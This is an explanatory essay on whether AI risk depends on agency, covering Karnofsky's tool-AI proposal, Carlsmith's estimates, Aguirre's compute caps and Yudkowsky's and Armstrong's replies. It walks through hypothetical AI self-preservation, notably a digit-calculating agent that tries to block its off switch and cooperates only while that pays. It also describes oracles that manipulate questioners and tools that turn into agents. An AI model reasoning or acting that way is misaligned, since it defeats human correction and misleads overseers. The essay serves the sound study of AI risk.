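# Tool AI and agent AI: the dispute over whether AI risk depends on agency

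## The risk argument and the place of agency in it

A tool AI works out answers or plans and shows them to people, who decide what to do. An agent AI carries out the actions it selects, without a person approving each one. If a shop's website had a fault, a tool AI would read the code and suggest a correction for a programmer to accept or reject, while an agent AI would edit the files, test the result and put the new version online.

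Some researchers fear that AI systems more capable than humans could permanently take control from them. In most versions of that fear, the AI pursues goals of its own (the agentic framing of AI risk). Since 2012, critics have replied that developers could build tools instead, or that writers on the subject assumed a goal-pursuing AI without showing that anyone would end up with one. Others answer that a powerful tool is dangerous too, or that competition will turn tools into agents.

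An existential risk is a risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential, a definition that Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) takes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Extinction is the clearest case, but a world in which people survive and never regain control of their future would probably count too. A system is goal-directed if we can explain or predict its behaviour well by citing an outcome it tends to bring about. For example, someone who plays a strong chess program can't predict its next move but can predict that it will win, and that prediction holds across many different games.

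A utility function assigns every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. In a conference talk, *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro explained the need for one using the example of a chess program that must also play checkers and so has to weigh one game against the other. If a win at chess scores 3 and a win at checkers scores 1, the program should choose a 50% chance of winning at chess, worth 1.5 on average, over a certain win at checkers. Expected utility is this average, with each outcome's number weighted by its probability.

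An oracle AI is an AI confined to answering questions. Writers often imagine it as having goals but no way to act on them except through its answers. This makes it hard to classify as a tool or an agent, because people decide whether to act on its answers, as with a tool, but it may choose those answers for their effects. For any AI system, whether a person approves each action is a separate question from whether the system pursues goals, and much of the dispute comes from people answering one when their opponents asked the other.

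### How a language model becomes an agent

The current debate centres on language models, which developers usually make in stages. In pretraining, a neural network (a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights) learns to predict text. Developers split a huge collection of documents into short pieces called tokens. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, normally the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7. The program adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. To write, the finished model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts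 again. The penalty does not depend on what the text does once somebody reads it.

Reinforcement learning scores a model on what its attempts achieve, rather than on how well its predictions match existing text. The model produces whole answers, or whole attempts at a task that can run to hundreds of steps. A human rater, a second model trained to imitate human raters, or an automatic check, such as running code to see whether it works, then scores them. The training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely, which amounts to raising the average score over everything the model might produce. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model. The trained model doesn't necessarily have the score as its goal, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, and several different internal tendencies could produce the same behaviour.

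Scaffolding is ordinary software that gives a model the means to act by running it in a loop. The software sends the model a task, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes some text, which may include a request to search the web or run a command. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or the software reaches a limit. Notes saved to a file serve as memory. At this level, a human in the loop is implemented as a line of code that waits for someone to click "approve". A developer can therefore use the same weights in a tool or an agent, and convert one into the other without further training.

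### The standard argument

The argument that such systems might turn against people is older than any of this machinery. Its usual sources are Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who set it out in a 2012 paper and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In compressed form:

1. Capable AI systems will act on final goals, meaning outcomes they pursue for their own sake. (This is the agency premise.)
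2. Those goals will probably differ from the goals people have.
3. For most final goals, it is useful to stay in operation, to keep the same goals and to gain resources and power.
4. So a capable enough AI will tend to gain power and to resist people who try to correct it or switch it off.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, attributes certain "drives" to sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". But his derivation starts from goal-seeking systems. He argues that these have reason to improve themselves, then to represent their goals as a utility function, then to protect that function from changes. The conclusion applies to systems of any design only if every advanced system is goal-seeking (Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, later complained that Omohundro had put this into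 his definition of AI). Bostrom's two theses also describe how a very intelligent agent would behave, but do not themselves give any reason to think that an AI will be an agent.

The second premise draws on the orthogonality thesis from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and an agent could have plenty of it while caring only about counting grains of sand. If the thesis is right, high intelligence doesn't guarantee that a machine will work out what is right and do it. The premise needs further support, though, because it is a claim about what is probable and the thesis only covers what is possible in principle. Bostrom adds that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with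 human values. Carlsmith gives a reason that fits present methods better, which is that developers select systems for how they score on measurable behaviour, and don't directly control or understand the objectives that produce the score.

The third premise, which Bostrom named the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. Suppose an agent's utility is the number of digits of pi stored on its disk. It has a million digits, another day's work would bring it to two million, and its operators are about to switch it off. If it complies, its utility is 1,000,000. If an attempt to block the switch has a one in ten chance of working and leaves the agent no worse off when it fails, the expected utility of trying is 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 2,000,000 = 1,100,000, so the agent tries. It doesn't need to fear death to do this, and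 the same calculation applies to an agent that makes paperclips. The agent would also have reason to resist having its goal rewritten, because it would then stop calculating digits.

If the operators wipe 200,000 digits from the disk after a failed attempt, trying is worth 0.9 × 800,000 + 0.1 × 2,000,000 = 920,000, and the agent lets them switch it off, even though its goal has not changed. Bostrom warns that such an agent might therefore cooperate as long as cooperation served its goal, and stop when its situation changed.

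Modest goals don't obviously reduce the risk. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to count them again and again, as long as no other action scored higher. Bostrom also recognizes limits to the thesis. Agents with strong rivals may find that seizing resources isn't worthwhile, and an agent that needs others to trust its promises may have reason to change its own final goals. Omohundro notes in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) that an agent can also protect itself by making copies, which makes the loss of any one copy matter less.

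As evidence for premise three outside arithmetic, Carlsmith points to an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek. Hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and seekers for seeing them, but neither team earned any for touching the blocks and ramps around them. The hiders learned to wall themselves in with blocks, and the seekers learned to climb over with a ramp. The hiders then learned to grab the ramp first and lock it away. This is resource acquisition of a sort. It is weak evidence about resisting human control because, as Carlsmith notes, it isn't clear how much planning the players did, and the trainers had made no effort to discourage the behaviour.

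Carlsmith treats the thesis as an empirical claim with possible exceptions. One is an AI that runs an electrical grid and schemes to send all the power to one town, but never considers options like seizing more computers. Training might produce such a system, but Carlsmith is doubtful, because the system would have to keep overlooking a useful option that it knew enough to recognize. Philosophers have since challenged the thesis with formal decision theory.

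The agency premise is so important because the argument concerns irreversible harm. A reactor meltdown does enormous damage, but the contamination doesn't resist the clean-up. Carlsmith argues that harm from an AI that seeks no power is limited by the power it already has, and that people could notice and correct the harm. An agent that plans against correction removes that safety margin. Without the agency premise, the argument no longer explains why an AI failure would be irreversible, though some other argument might.

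### Carlsmith's numbers

Carlsmith's report, written while he was a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the most explicit attempt to put figures on the argument. He defines a class of systems, which he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware), by three properties, without referring to utility maximisation. They have advanced capability, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power today, such as scientific research, hacking, political strategy or persuasion. They plan agentically, meaning they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. They also have strategic awareness, which means this model represents the consequences of gaining and keeping power over people.

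The definition of an APS system doesn't match the distinction between tools and agents. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, counts as an agentic planner but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. A thermostat doesn't plan. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify on that basis alone, since it may not have chosen the text to promote an objective. But an oracle, a system that can only answer questions, can qualify if it chooses its answers to promote an objective.

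His argument has six premises. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, and all of them concern the period before 2070.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| 3. APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
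| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This scales up until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of the six premises' probabilities is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5 per cent. Carlsmith treated this as a rough estimate. When he used low and high probabilities for every premise, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent.

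Agency enters the argument through the first two premises, most clearly through the second. That premise uses "incentives" broadly, to cover cases where planning is useful for the task, where training a planner is just the most efficient way to get the task done, and where planning appears in a sophisticated system although nobody asked for it. Carlsmith puts most weight on usefulness, and says he would be substantially reassured to learn that APS systems weren't uniquely useful. A more sceptical reader might halve his probability for the second premise to 40 per cent, which would lower his overall estimate to 2.6 per cent. Halving the first as well would lower it to 1.3 per cent, though his doubts about that premise mostly concern how fast AI would progress.

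Halving the probability of any other premise would also halve the product, but agency is special because the last four premises are all about what APS systems would do, and don't apply if nobody builds any. On Carlsmith's 2021 figures, treating the first two premises as certain and leaving the rest unchanged gives a total of 9.9 per cent, so conceding everything about agency roughly doubles the risk. Most of the remaining doubt is about how hard it is to control what such systems pursue and whether people could recover after serious failures.

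The method may push the answer down. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that the premises lead people to ask whether a particular system will disempower humanity, when safety requires that no developer anywhere deploys one that does. Carlsmith describes the product as a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, because systems outside his definition might seek power too. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He excludes catastrophes that don't centre on power-seeking.

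Carlsmith chose these figures when GPT-3 was the best-known language model, and developers have since begun selling agents built on language models to the public. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10 per cent. In November 2025, as he was leaving for a job at the AI developer Anthropic, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he put a "double-digit" probability on the technology destroying humanity's entire future. That estimate has no 2070 deadline and isn't restricted to the six premises, so it can't be compared directly with the 5 per cent, but his concern has clearly grown.

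People reject or qualify the agency premise in different ways. Karnofsky proposed making it false by building tools and leaving the acting to people. Some reply that a tool capable enough to be worth having would be dangerous anyway, and others that agents will outcompete tools in the market whatever cautious developers prefer. The engineer Eric Drexler expects advanced AI to take the form of many specialised services, with no single agent whose goals matter. Some critics think the premise never had adequate support. Others accept that AI could be catastrophic but deny that it would need goals to cause a catastrophe, because people can misuse a tool or gradually hand their institutions over to one.

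## The case for building AI as a tool

Karnofsky made the case for tools in a May 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). People kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky and others worked on what they called Friendly AI. The institute thought somebody might build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Karnofsky took to mean a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It expected an AGI to reshape the world to maximise a utility function, so it believed researchers had to find an acceptable function before anyone switched such a machine on.

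He thought AGI could be dangerous. Even if the institute built one whose utility function had been checked and approved by 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people, he put the chance of disaster at over 90 per cent. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way, and this plan allowed no trial run. He wanted an AGI that people could experiment with before they relied on it, and he thought ordinary software already worked in the right way.

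### Google Maps and the two instruction sets

In Karnofsky's description, Google Maps scores several possible routes on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program plans routes far better than Karnofsky does. He granted that one could fit a utility function to its behaviour afterwards, as one can to any behaviour. But no such function drives the program, so he saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone. IBM's quiz program Watson answered aloud on the television show *Jeopardy!* but could just as easily have listed its candidate answers with their scores.

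In his more general version, a tool and an agent can share the same first instruction, which is to calculate the action that would maximise some parameter P, given data set D. The agent's next instruction is to execute that action, while the tool's is to summarise the calculation for a user, including the action's likely consequences and which other actions scored well.

*Tools versus agents*, a later LessWrong post, applies this to an AI asked to "prevent human suffering". The AI produces two plans, one to kill all humans and the other to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. If P is only the amount of suffering, with less being better, killing everyone could score very well. An agent that ranked this plan first would carry it out, whereas the user of a tool would read it, see that P was badly chosen and change it.

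Karnofsky had written the idea out as code a year earlier, in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, began by phone and continued by email for six weeks. Karnofsky's first program had two lines. One predicted the consequences of a hypothetical action and the other printed the prediction. A few days later he sent a fuller version, which simplifies to this:

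```
goal = work_out_what_the_user_wants()
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = rate(outcome, goal)
    if score is the highest so far: best = action
report(best)
```

The data and the list of possible actions are fixed in advance. Like a route map, the report breaks the chosen action into parts and shows what the program predicts at different times and under different conditions. Karnofsky thought only the prediction function would need abilities beyond those of the people and computers of 2011. To make the program an agent, a programmer would replace "report" with "execute" in the last line.

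The argument depends on how easily programmers can make a program report an action instead of executing it. Karnofsky claimed that they can do this wherever calculating the action is separable from executing it, and that the two are separable in most or all modern software. He suspected that they are also separable in intelligence itself, since it seems to involve considering actions and scoring them before taking any, though he was "not highly confident" of this. The tool is instructed to calculate which action would maximise a quantity P and to report that action. Neither instruction tells it to maximise P in the world, so he considered it a category error to describe the tool as wanting anything.

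If he was right, the standard argument fails at its first premise. The pi-calculating agent described earlier tries to block its off switch because it acts on the result of its calculation. A tool that did the same calculation would only print its finding that blocking the switch has the higher expected score, and the operators would read this and switch the tool off.

For a program written like the one above, the claim is hard to dispute. A language model, however, contains no line of code that lists actions and scores them. Its developer can still require a person to approve any plan before it is carried out, but that person has to rely on the model's own description of the plan, which may not match the computation that produced it. The approval step therefore gives the person control over the action, but not the transparent view of the reasoning that Karnofsky had also promised.

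Tallinn worried mainly about how long a tool would remain one. Somebody could connect it to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried it for which data packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sent them. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably be easy. He also called his own program "enormously dangerous", because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. But he worried more about a person using it to take over the world than about somebody attaching a goal to it. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user who accepted checks from other people.

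Near the end, Tallinn summarised Karnofsky as being at least 99 per cent sure that the first AGI would be a program of this kind, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to create an AGI of another kind. Tallinn put the probability of all three below 10 per cent, and probably below 1 per cent. Karnofsky replied that this wasn't exactly his position but captured his main intuitions. He thought they disagreed less about computer science than about how to handle uncertainty and how people would use such a program.

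### Tools and oracles

In 2011 Karnofsky called his program a form of oracle, but by 2012 he wanted to distinguish tools from oracles because neither of the two descriptions of oracles he had found fit his idea. Some writers imagined a hostile AI shut in a box, with people trying to force useful answers out of it. Others imagined an AI with a utility function so well designed that it wanted to answer helpfully, which he thought would be about as hard to build as Friendly AI. His tool has no motives. It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate manipulation. The argument that a boxed AI would talk its way out therefore doesn't apply to a tool unless someone shows that the tool would gain something by getting out.

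In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (June 2012), Yudkowsky wrote that Karnofsky's plan hid most of the difficulty inside phrases like "report to the user". Karnofsky tried to be more precise in the comments by using AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reward-maximising agent. Given an efficient approximation of AIXI, he would have the program compute the best policy but give it no means of carrying the policy out. Fixed procedures, not themselves designed to maximise anything, would print the policy and answer questions about its effects. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, implement the policy by other means, and repeat the process. They would automate more of the process only after the program had reliably produced good policies.

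Karnofsky treated tool AGI partly as a step toward a safe agent. He expected that it could help people work out what a Friendly utility function would be, and let them test any candidate before giving it to an agent.

### The objections he expected

One objection was that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that this would inevitably produce an agent. Karnofsky doubted both claims. He thought developers could run a tool through a set number of rounds of improvement and stop with a better tool. He also thought that a program able to improve its own general intelligence would already be very useful as a tool. In the emails he said that if he owned one, he would ask it for medical advances or superweapons before asking it to improve itself.

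Another objection was that a program might need more data to score its options well, and that collecting data is a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that the tool treats its data as fixed, and that if more would help, it can output a recommendation of what to collect and why. He allowed it a small set of safe actions chosen in advance, such as running a Google search, and thought people could stop reviewing particular kinds of data collection once they had seen them work. This makes the difference between a tool and an agent a matter of degree. A language model that searches the web and runs commands before answering a question has the same kind of permission, but for a much larger set of actions.

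The last objection was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky replied that anyone this reckless would also ignore Friendliness research, because using it would slow them down. His remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. In the emails he added that a greedy owner would ask the tool how to take over the world and would not want to let it loose. This is a good reply to the institute, whose research would not have helped. But in making it, Karnofsky concedes that tools are safe only if somebody prevents others from building agents, and he doesn't say who would do that. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern says Karnofsky apparently introduced the term "tool AI" but argues that tools would lose out to agents.

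One of Karnofsky's main complaints was that the institute had published almost nothing on why an AGI would have to be an agent. People often referred him to Omohundro's 2008 paper, but its introduction defines an artificial intelligence as a system that "has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world", so the premise Karnofsky disputed was part of the definition. He found the same assumption in an overview by two of the institute's researchers. Its response to the idea of question-answering machines was to cite a paper on oracles, which seemed to assume an agent in a box. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI needs goals in order to decide how to think, but Karnofsky found this argument vague and thought existing software was evidence against it.

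### Karnofsky's change of mind

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) listed the risks of advanced AI as one of the three, and he explained his reasons at length in a companion document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that computer scientists ignored the institute because they knew of a strong argument against it, and his best guess at that argument was the distinction between tools and agents. After he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in the field, he came to think that their colleagues were largely uninterested in the institute's topics, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of seeming unserious, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, he saw no AI researcher criticise it on the grounds he had proposed,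 which made him doubt that the distinction mattered at all.

That is evidence of what experts believed, but it doesn't show where the 2012 argument goes wrong. His technical reason is more informative. After learning more about deep learning, the training of large neural networks, and about reinforcement learning, he thought that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Both methods also made it extremely hard to see how a program reached its results. He still thought the tool approach had potential, but he now saw a greater risk that it would be infeasible.

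Karnofsky had partly anticipated this in 2012. He conceded that some routes to AGI, such as copying a human brain without understanding it, might rule out a tool mode, but argued that those routes would mostly rule out the institute's Friendliness theory too. He challenged the institute to name a route on which programmers could design a utility function but couldn't make the system report its chosen action instead of carrying it out. Deep learning is not such a route, because its programmers don't write the system's goals. It is closer to copying a brain, and for that case his argument showed only that the institute's plan would fail as well.

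His emphasis later changed. In an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that AI needn't be superintelligent to be dangerous, because if the world's computers could run tens or hundreds of billions of human-level systems, those systems would do most of the world's thinking. He reminded listeners that his wife is the president of Anthropic. He has since joined the company and told Wiblin, who interviewed him for the same podcast, that safety work is no longer mainly theoretical and now has plenty of concrete jobs to fill.

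The 2012 post also made a forecast, that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, West (2023) welcomed this forecast as relatively concrete. The forecast has fit the first versions of products better than later ones. Most people first used language models as chatbots that left it to the user to act, and developers then gave the models the means to act.

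### Limits that would leave tools alone

If developers won't stop at tools by choice, governments could try to make them. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes this in his book-length essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, with Tallinn and the MIT professor Max Tegmark, among others. Aguirre argues that the danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He defines AGI as a system with all three at or above the level of the most capable humans, and wants governments to prevent anyone from building one until people know how to control it.

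Aguirre uses "tool AI" for systems that stay under human control and do not combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable. AlphaGo is highly capable but only plays Go. Systems with two of the properties are more useful than those with one, and need more supervision. A self-driving car is an agent in Karnofsky's sense, since nobody approves each turn, but Aguirre would tolerate it because it only drives. Karnofsky's Google Maps AGI has generality and superhuman intelligence but no autonomy, so Aguirre's scheme allows it in principle. Aguirre does not call tools safe, and compares a tool to a chainsaw and an AGI to a pet tiger.

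His limits rely on computing power, which is easier to measure than any of the three properties. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation.

| Measure | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Reporting | Developers report any model above 10²⁵ FLOP in training or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in operation |
| Caps | No model output may draw on more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total, or run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second |
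| Liability | Developers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems are liable for harm without proof of fault, and executives may be personally liable |
| Licensing | Requirements rise with capability, from notifying a regulator to giving quantitative safety guarantees before development |

Developers could escape the stricter liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive or controllable. Aguirre hopes this would steer companies towards tools before regulators are ready. The caps are a backstop against superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. When he wrote, 10²⁷ FLOP was more than anyone had used to train a model. He thinks governments could enforce the caps because very few companies make advanced AI chips, and because the chips can carry locks that disable them unless a regulator keeps renewing permission. China and the United States would first each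 have to decide against superintelligence, and then agree on how to verify each other's compliance.

The caps on computation would become less effective over time. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given level of performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same rate held for the most capable systems, then after five years a developer could stay under the cap and still reach a level of performance that once took about 100 times as much computation (2.5⁵ ≈ 98). Aguirre acknowledges that regulators would then have to lower the caps or assess capabilities and risks directly.

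He argues that the world would give up surprisingly little. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. He admits that cures for diseases would arrive later, and calls this "a real cost".

Tegmark has taken the same position to wider audiences. According to Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI* (2024), he told a technology conference that useful tools don't require unregulated AGI, just as safe medicines don't require an unregulated drug industry. He calls systems with one or two of the three properties "the 95% AI", and Web Summit's *The 95% AI* reports that he would prohibit superintelligence until scientists can assure its safety and the public accepts it. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (October 2025), he explained why he and other experts wanted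 urgent action. In July 2026, a Democracy Now! interviewer quoted his complaint that American law regulates AI less than sandwiches. In the same interview, he again contrasted AGI with narrow tools, such as a pocket calculator or translation software that can't drive a car.

The most serious difficulty for the proposal is that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Aguirre acknowledges this in a footnote, where he says that pushing hard on any of the three properties tends to raise the others. Tallinn made the same point in 2011 with his example of a master program, and developers now routinely use scaffolding to turn models into agents. A company could therefore qualify for lighter treatment with a passive model that its customers turned into an agent. Aguirre suggests training models with a deliberately weakened ability to plan,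 or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has a design for a predictor without goals. Without such safeguards, regulators would have to monitor how people use a model as well as how its developer built it, and they couldn't monitor its use once its weights were public. For this reason, Aguirre wants strict limits on releasing powerful models for anyone to modify.

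## The case that a capable tool would still be dangerous

A tool that takes no action of its own still has to select what to show people. To be useful, it must search a huge number of possible plans or answers for one that scores well on some measure, and that search is a form of optimisation. If the measure is slightly wrong, a more powerful search is more likely to find an answer that scores well but would cause harm if used. People then act on the answer, so the tool affects the world through them.

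In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, a month after Karnofsky proposed building tools, Yudkowsky argued that building a safe tool would take nearly the same skills as building a safe agent, because both need a model of the world and some way to pick out the user within it. He didn't say that a tool was the wrong thing to build. He granted that a tool that never rewrote its own code would avoid one set of problems, but he thought it unlikely that anyone could make a smarter-than-human AI that way.

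### What the Google Maps program leaves out

Karnofsky's program for a "Google Maps AGI" rates each possible action and reports the best. Yudkowsky called four of its parts "magical", meaning only that nobody had explained how they would work. These parts work out what the user wants, predict what an action would lead to, find a good action without trying them all, and explain the result.

Even listing a plan's effects requires a model of what people value. Yudkowsky imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A program can't print every effect of a plan, because there are far too many and most are trivial, so it would mention the music only if its model included the fact that the music matters. A user who asks about a plan's effects is therefore relying on the program to model human values accurately, which is a large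 part of what makes a safe agent hard to build.

Yudkowsky's complaint about the world model came up when Karnofsky restated his proposal using AIXI, the mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising agent. AIXI predicts only its own future inputs, by combining an enormous number of programs that may represent the world in any way. Its designers can set it to maximise anything they can compute from those inputs, such as the camera readings a cured patient would produce, but they can't give it the goal of curing the patient. Yudkowsky said that nobody knew how to specify a goal about the world itself, even for a very simple simulated universe and with unlimited computing power. Karnofsky replied that he had used AIXI only to be precise, and that Google Maps also works from limited inputs yet makes good predictions about real roads.

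The planner is the least realistic part of the program. If a plan has 30 steps and each step has 10 options, there are 10³⁰ plans, and a computer that rated a billion per second would need about 30 trillion years to rate them all. Route planners can avoid rating every route by using A* search, which always extends the most promising partial route, judged by the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance remaining. If the estimate is never too high, A* finds the shortest route. When A* is too slow, a programmer can multiply the estimate by, say, 1.5. The search then usually finishes sooner, but the route may be up to 1.5 times as long as the shortest one.

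For some problems nobody has a good estimate to start from. Anyone can count the moves in a proposed solution to a Rubik's Cube, but there is no quick way to measure how far a scrambled cube is from being solved. According to Yudkowsky, it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. The plan a tool recommends therefore depends on both the score and which plans its search finds easily, but a user who adjusts the settings may change only the score.

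People solved the cube by inventing new algorithms and running them on computers. Yudkowsky also concluded that a tool would need to do original research and write its own programs to outdo humanity at such problems. A commenter objected that automated theorem provers had already found results that people hadn't, without doing anything like human research or rewriting their own code.

Explaining a tool's result is hard because the real reasons may be too long to read. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its reasons were a tree of billions of possible continuations. Yudkowsky wrote that if a tool printed a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, people couldn't even verify for themselves that the protein would fold as predicted.

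This worry applies to some outputs much more than others. Anyone can check a 20-move solution to a Rubik's Cube by turning the cube, and a laboratory can make a protein and test it. But there may be no way to test a plan for running a country's economy without carrying it out, in which case people would be approving the plan based on a summary.

### The patient who wants a cheap cure

Yudkowsky argued that a tool could still be dangerous even if its plans were required to be understandable. In his example, adapted from a commenter called Viliam_Bur, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool outputs a report that there is no way, that death is coming soon and is unavoidable, and that the report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

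How the tool fails depends on how it scores its possible answers:

- If it scores the accuracy of the predictions it gives the patient, this answer does very well. It predicted an early death and the patient died, even if the patient would have recovered without reading it.
- If it scores how good the outcome is, accuracy no longer counts. The tool might print a false diagnosis because the false diagnosis would get the patient to take the best treatment. The patient might be cured, but nobody could now trust the tool's predictions, which were supposed to let people reject bad plans.
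- If it scores how happy the patient is afterwards, an answer that persuades the patient to take drugs could beat a real cure.

Yudkowsky didn't claim that any one of these failures was certain. A developer could combine the rules, and a tool with a human-level grasp of language would infer that people who ask for a cure want to survive it. But under any of these rules, however well worded, the tool chooses its words for their effect on the reader.

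Karnofsky's program doesn't obviously work this way. Its loop rates actions, such as taking a certain drug, and a fixed procedure prints the results only after the loop has finished. Such a program could never select a false prognosis for its high score, because it never scores what it prints. This is the best reply to the disease example, and it holds even if the program scores actions wrongly.

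Yudkowsky answered that explaining a superhuman plan to people would probably require predicting which sentences they would understand and which they would misread, and choosing sentences accordingly. He thought a fixed translation might be possible but would be hard. Karnofsky pointed out that nobody could follow Google Maps's raw calculations either, yet the map it draws is clear. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, so it would be much harder to say why it recommended a film. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good interfaces for finding out, and neither pursued the point further.

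Deep learning has since made the fixed printing step harder to arrange, because a language model produces its plan and its explanation by the same process. Training the model on human ratings also rewards answers for how a person reacts to them, which is uncomfortably close to scoring the patient's happiness. Raters can mark down only the falsehoods they notice.

### Oracles that influence their questioners

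An AI with goals beyond the conversation would have a stronger reason to choose its words for their effects. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) find that restricting an AI to the role of an oracle, which only answers questions, still leaves considerable challenges. Suppose an oracle's goal requires more computing power. It can't buy any, but when a manager asks how to spend next year's budget, it can give the answer most likely to lead to a purchase, possibly without saying anything false.

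Cutting the oracle off from the internet doesn't stop it from manipulating people through its answers, since its operators built it to answer questions. They could erase its memory between questions, which would stop it from learning a particular person's weaknesses, or ask only questions whose answers they can check, but both precautions make the oracle less useful.

It is less clear why an oracle would have such goals. The Alignment Forum's entry *Oracle AI* describes an argument that an oracle must do some optimisation. Only a few of the many things it could believe are correct, so it must have a method of selecting them, and that method is an optimisation process whose goal is correct beliefs. This is true, but it does not show that the oracle would manipulate anyone. Selecting the belief that best fits the evidence is different from selecting the answer with the most useful effects.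 An oracle has a reason to influence people only if it chooses its answers for their effects, perhaps to get more data and so have more accurate beliefs later.

### Plans that turn the tool into an agent

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, later argued that a tool could lead to an agent even if it only recommended plans. *Tools want to become agents* (Armstrong, 2014) starts with a tool that looks for the best plan within its owner's resources, such as money, energy and social influence. The AI is also one of the owner's resources, and it may be more effective than the others. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the AI becomes more capable.

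A tool's plan could create an agent without saying so openly. It might be a complicated scheme that creates one as a side effect, or one that copies the tool's software into an agent. It might also arrange for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice, which would make the tool an agent in practice.

Armstrong argued that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop doesn't limit what the plan contains. The tool can stop calculating as instructed after printing a plan that starts an agent. He was replying to a commenter who objected that a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop wouldn't turn itself into a paperclip-making agent, because the agent wouldn't stop. The commenter compared Armstrong's scenario to asking Google Maps for the way to Tunbridge Wells and getting a route to Timbuktu. But Google Maps can only combine roads, so none of its possible plans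 involve changing Google Maps. Armstrong's argument applies to a tool whose possible plans include uses of its own software.

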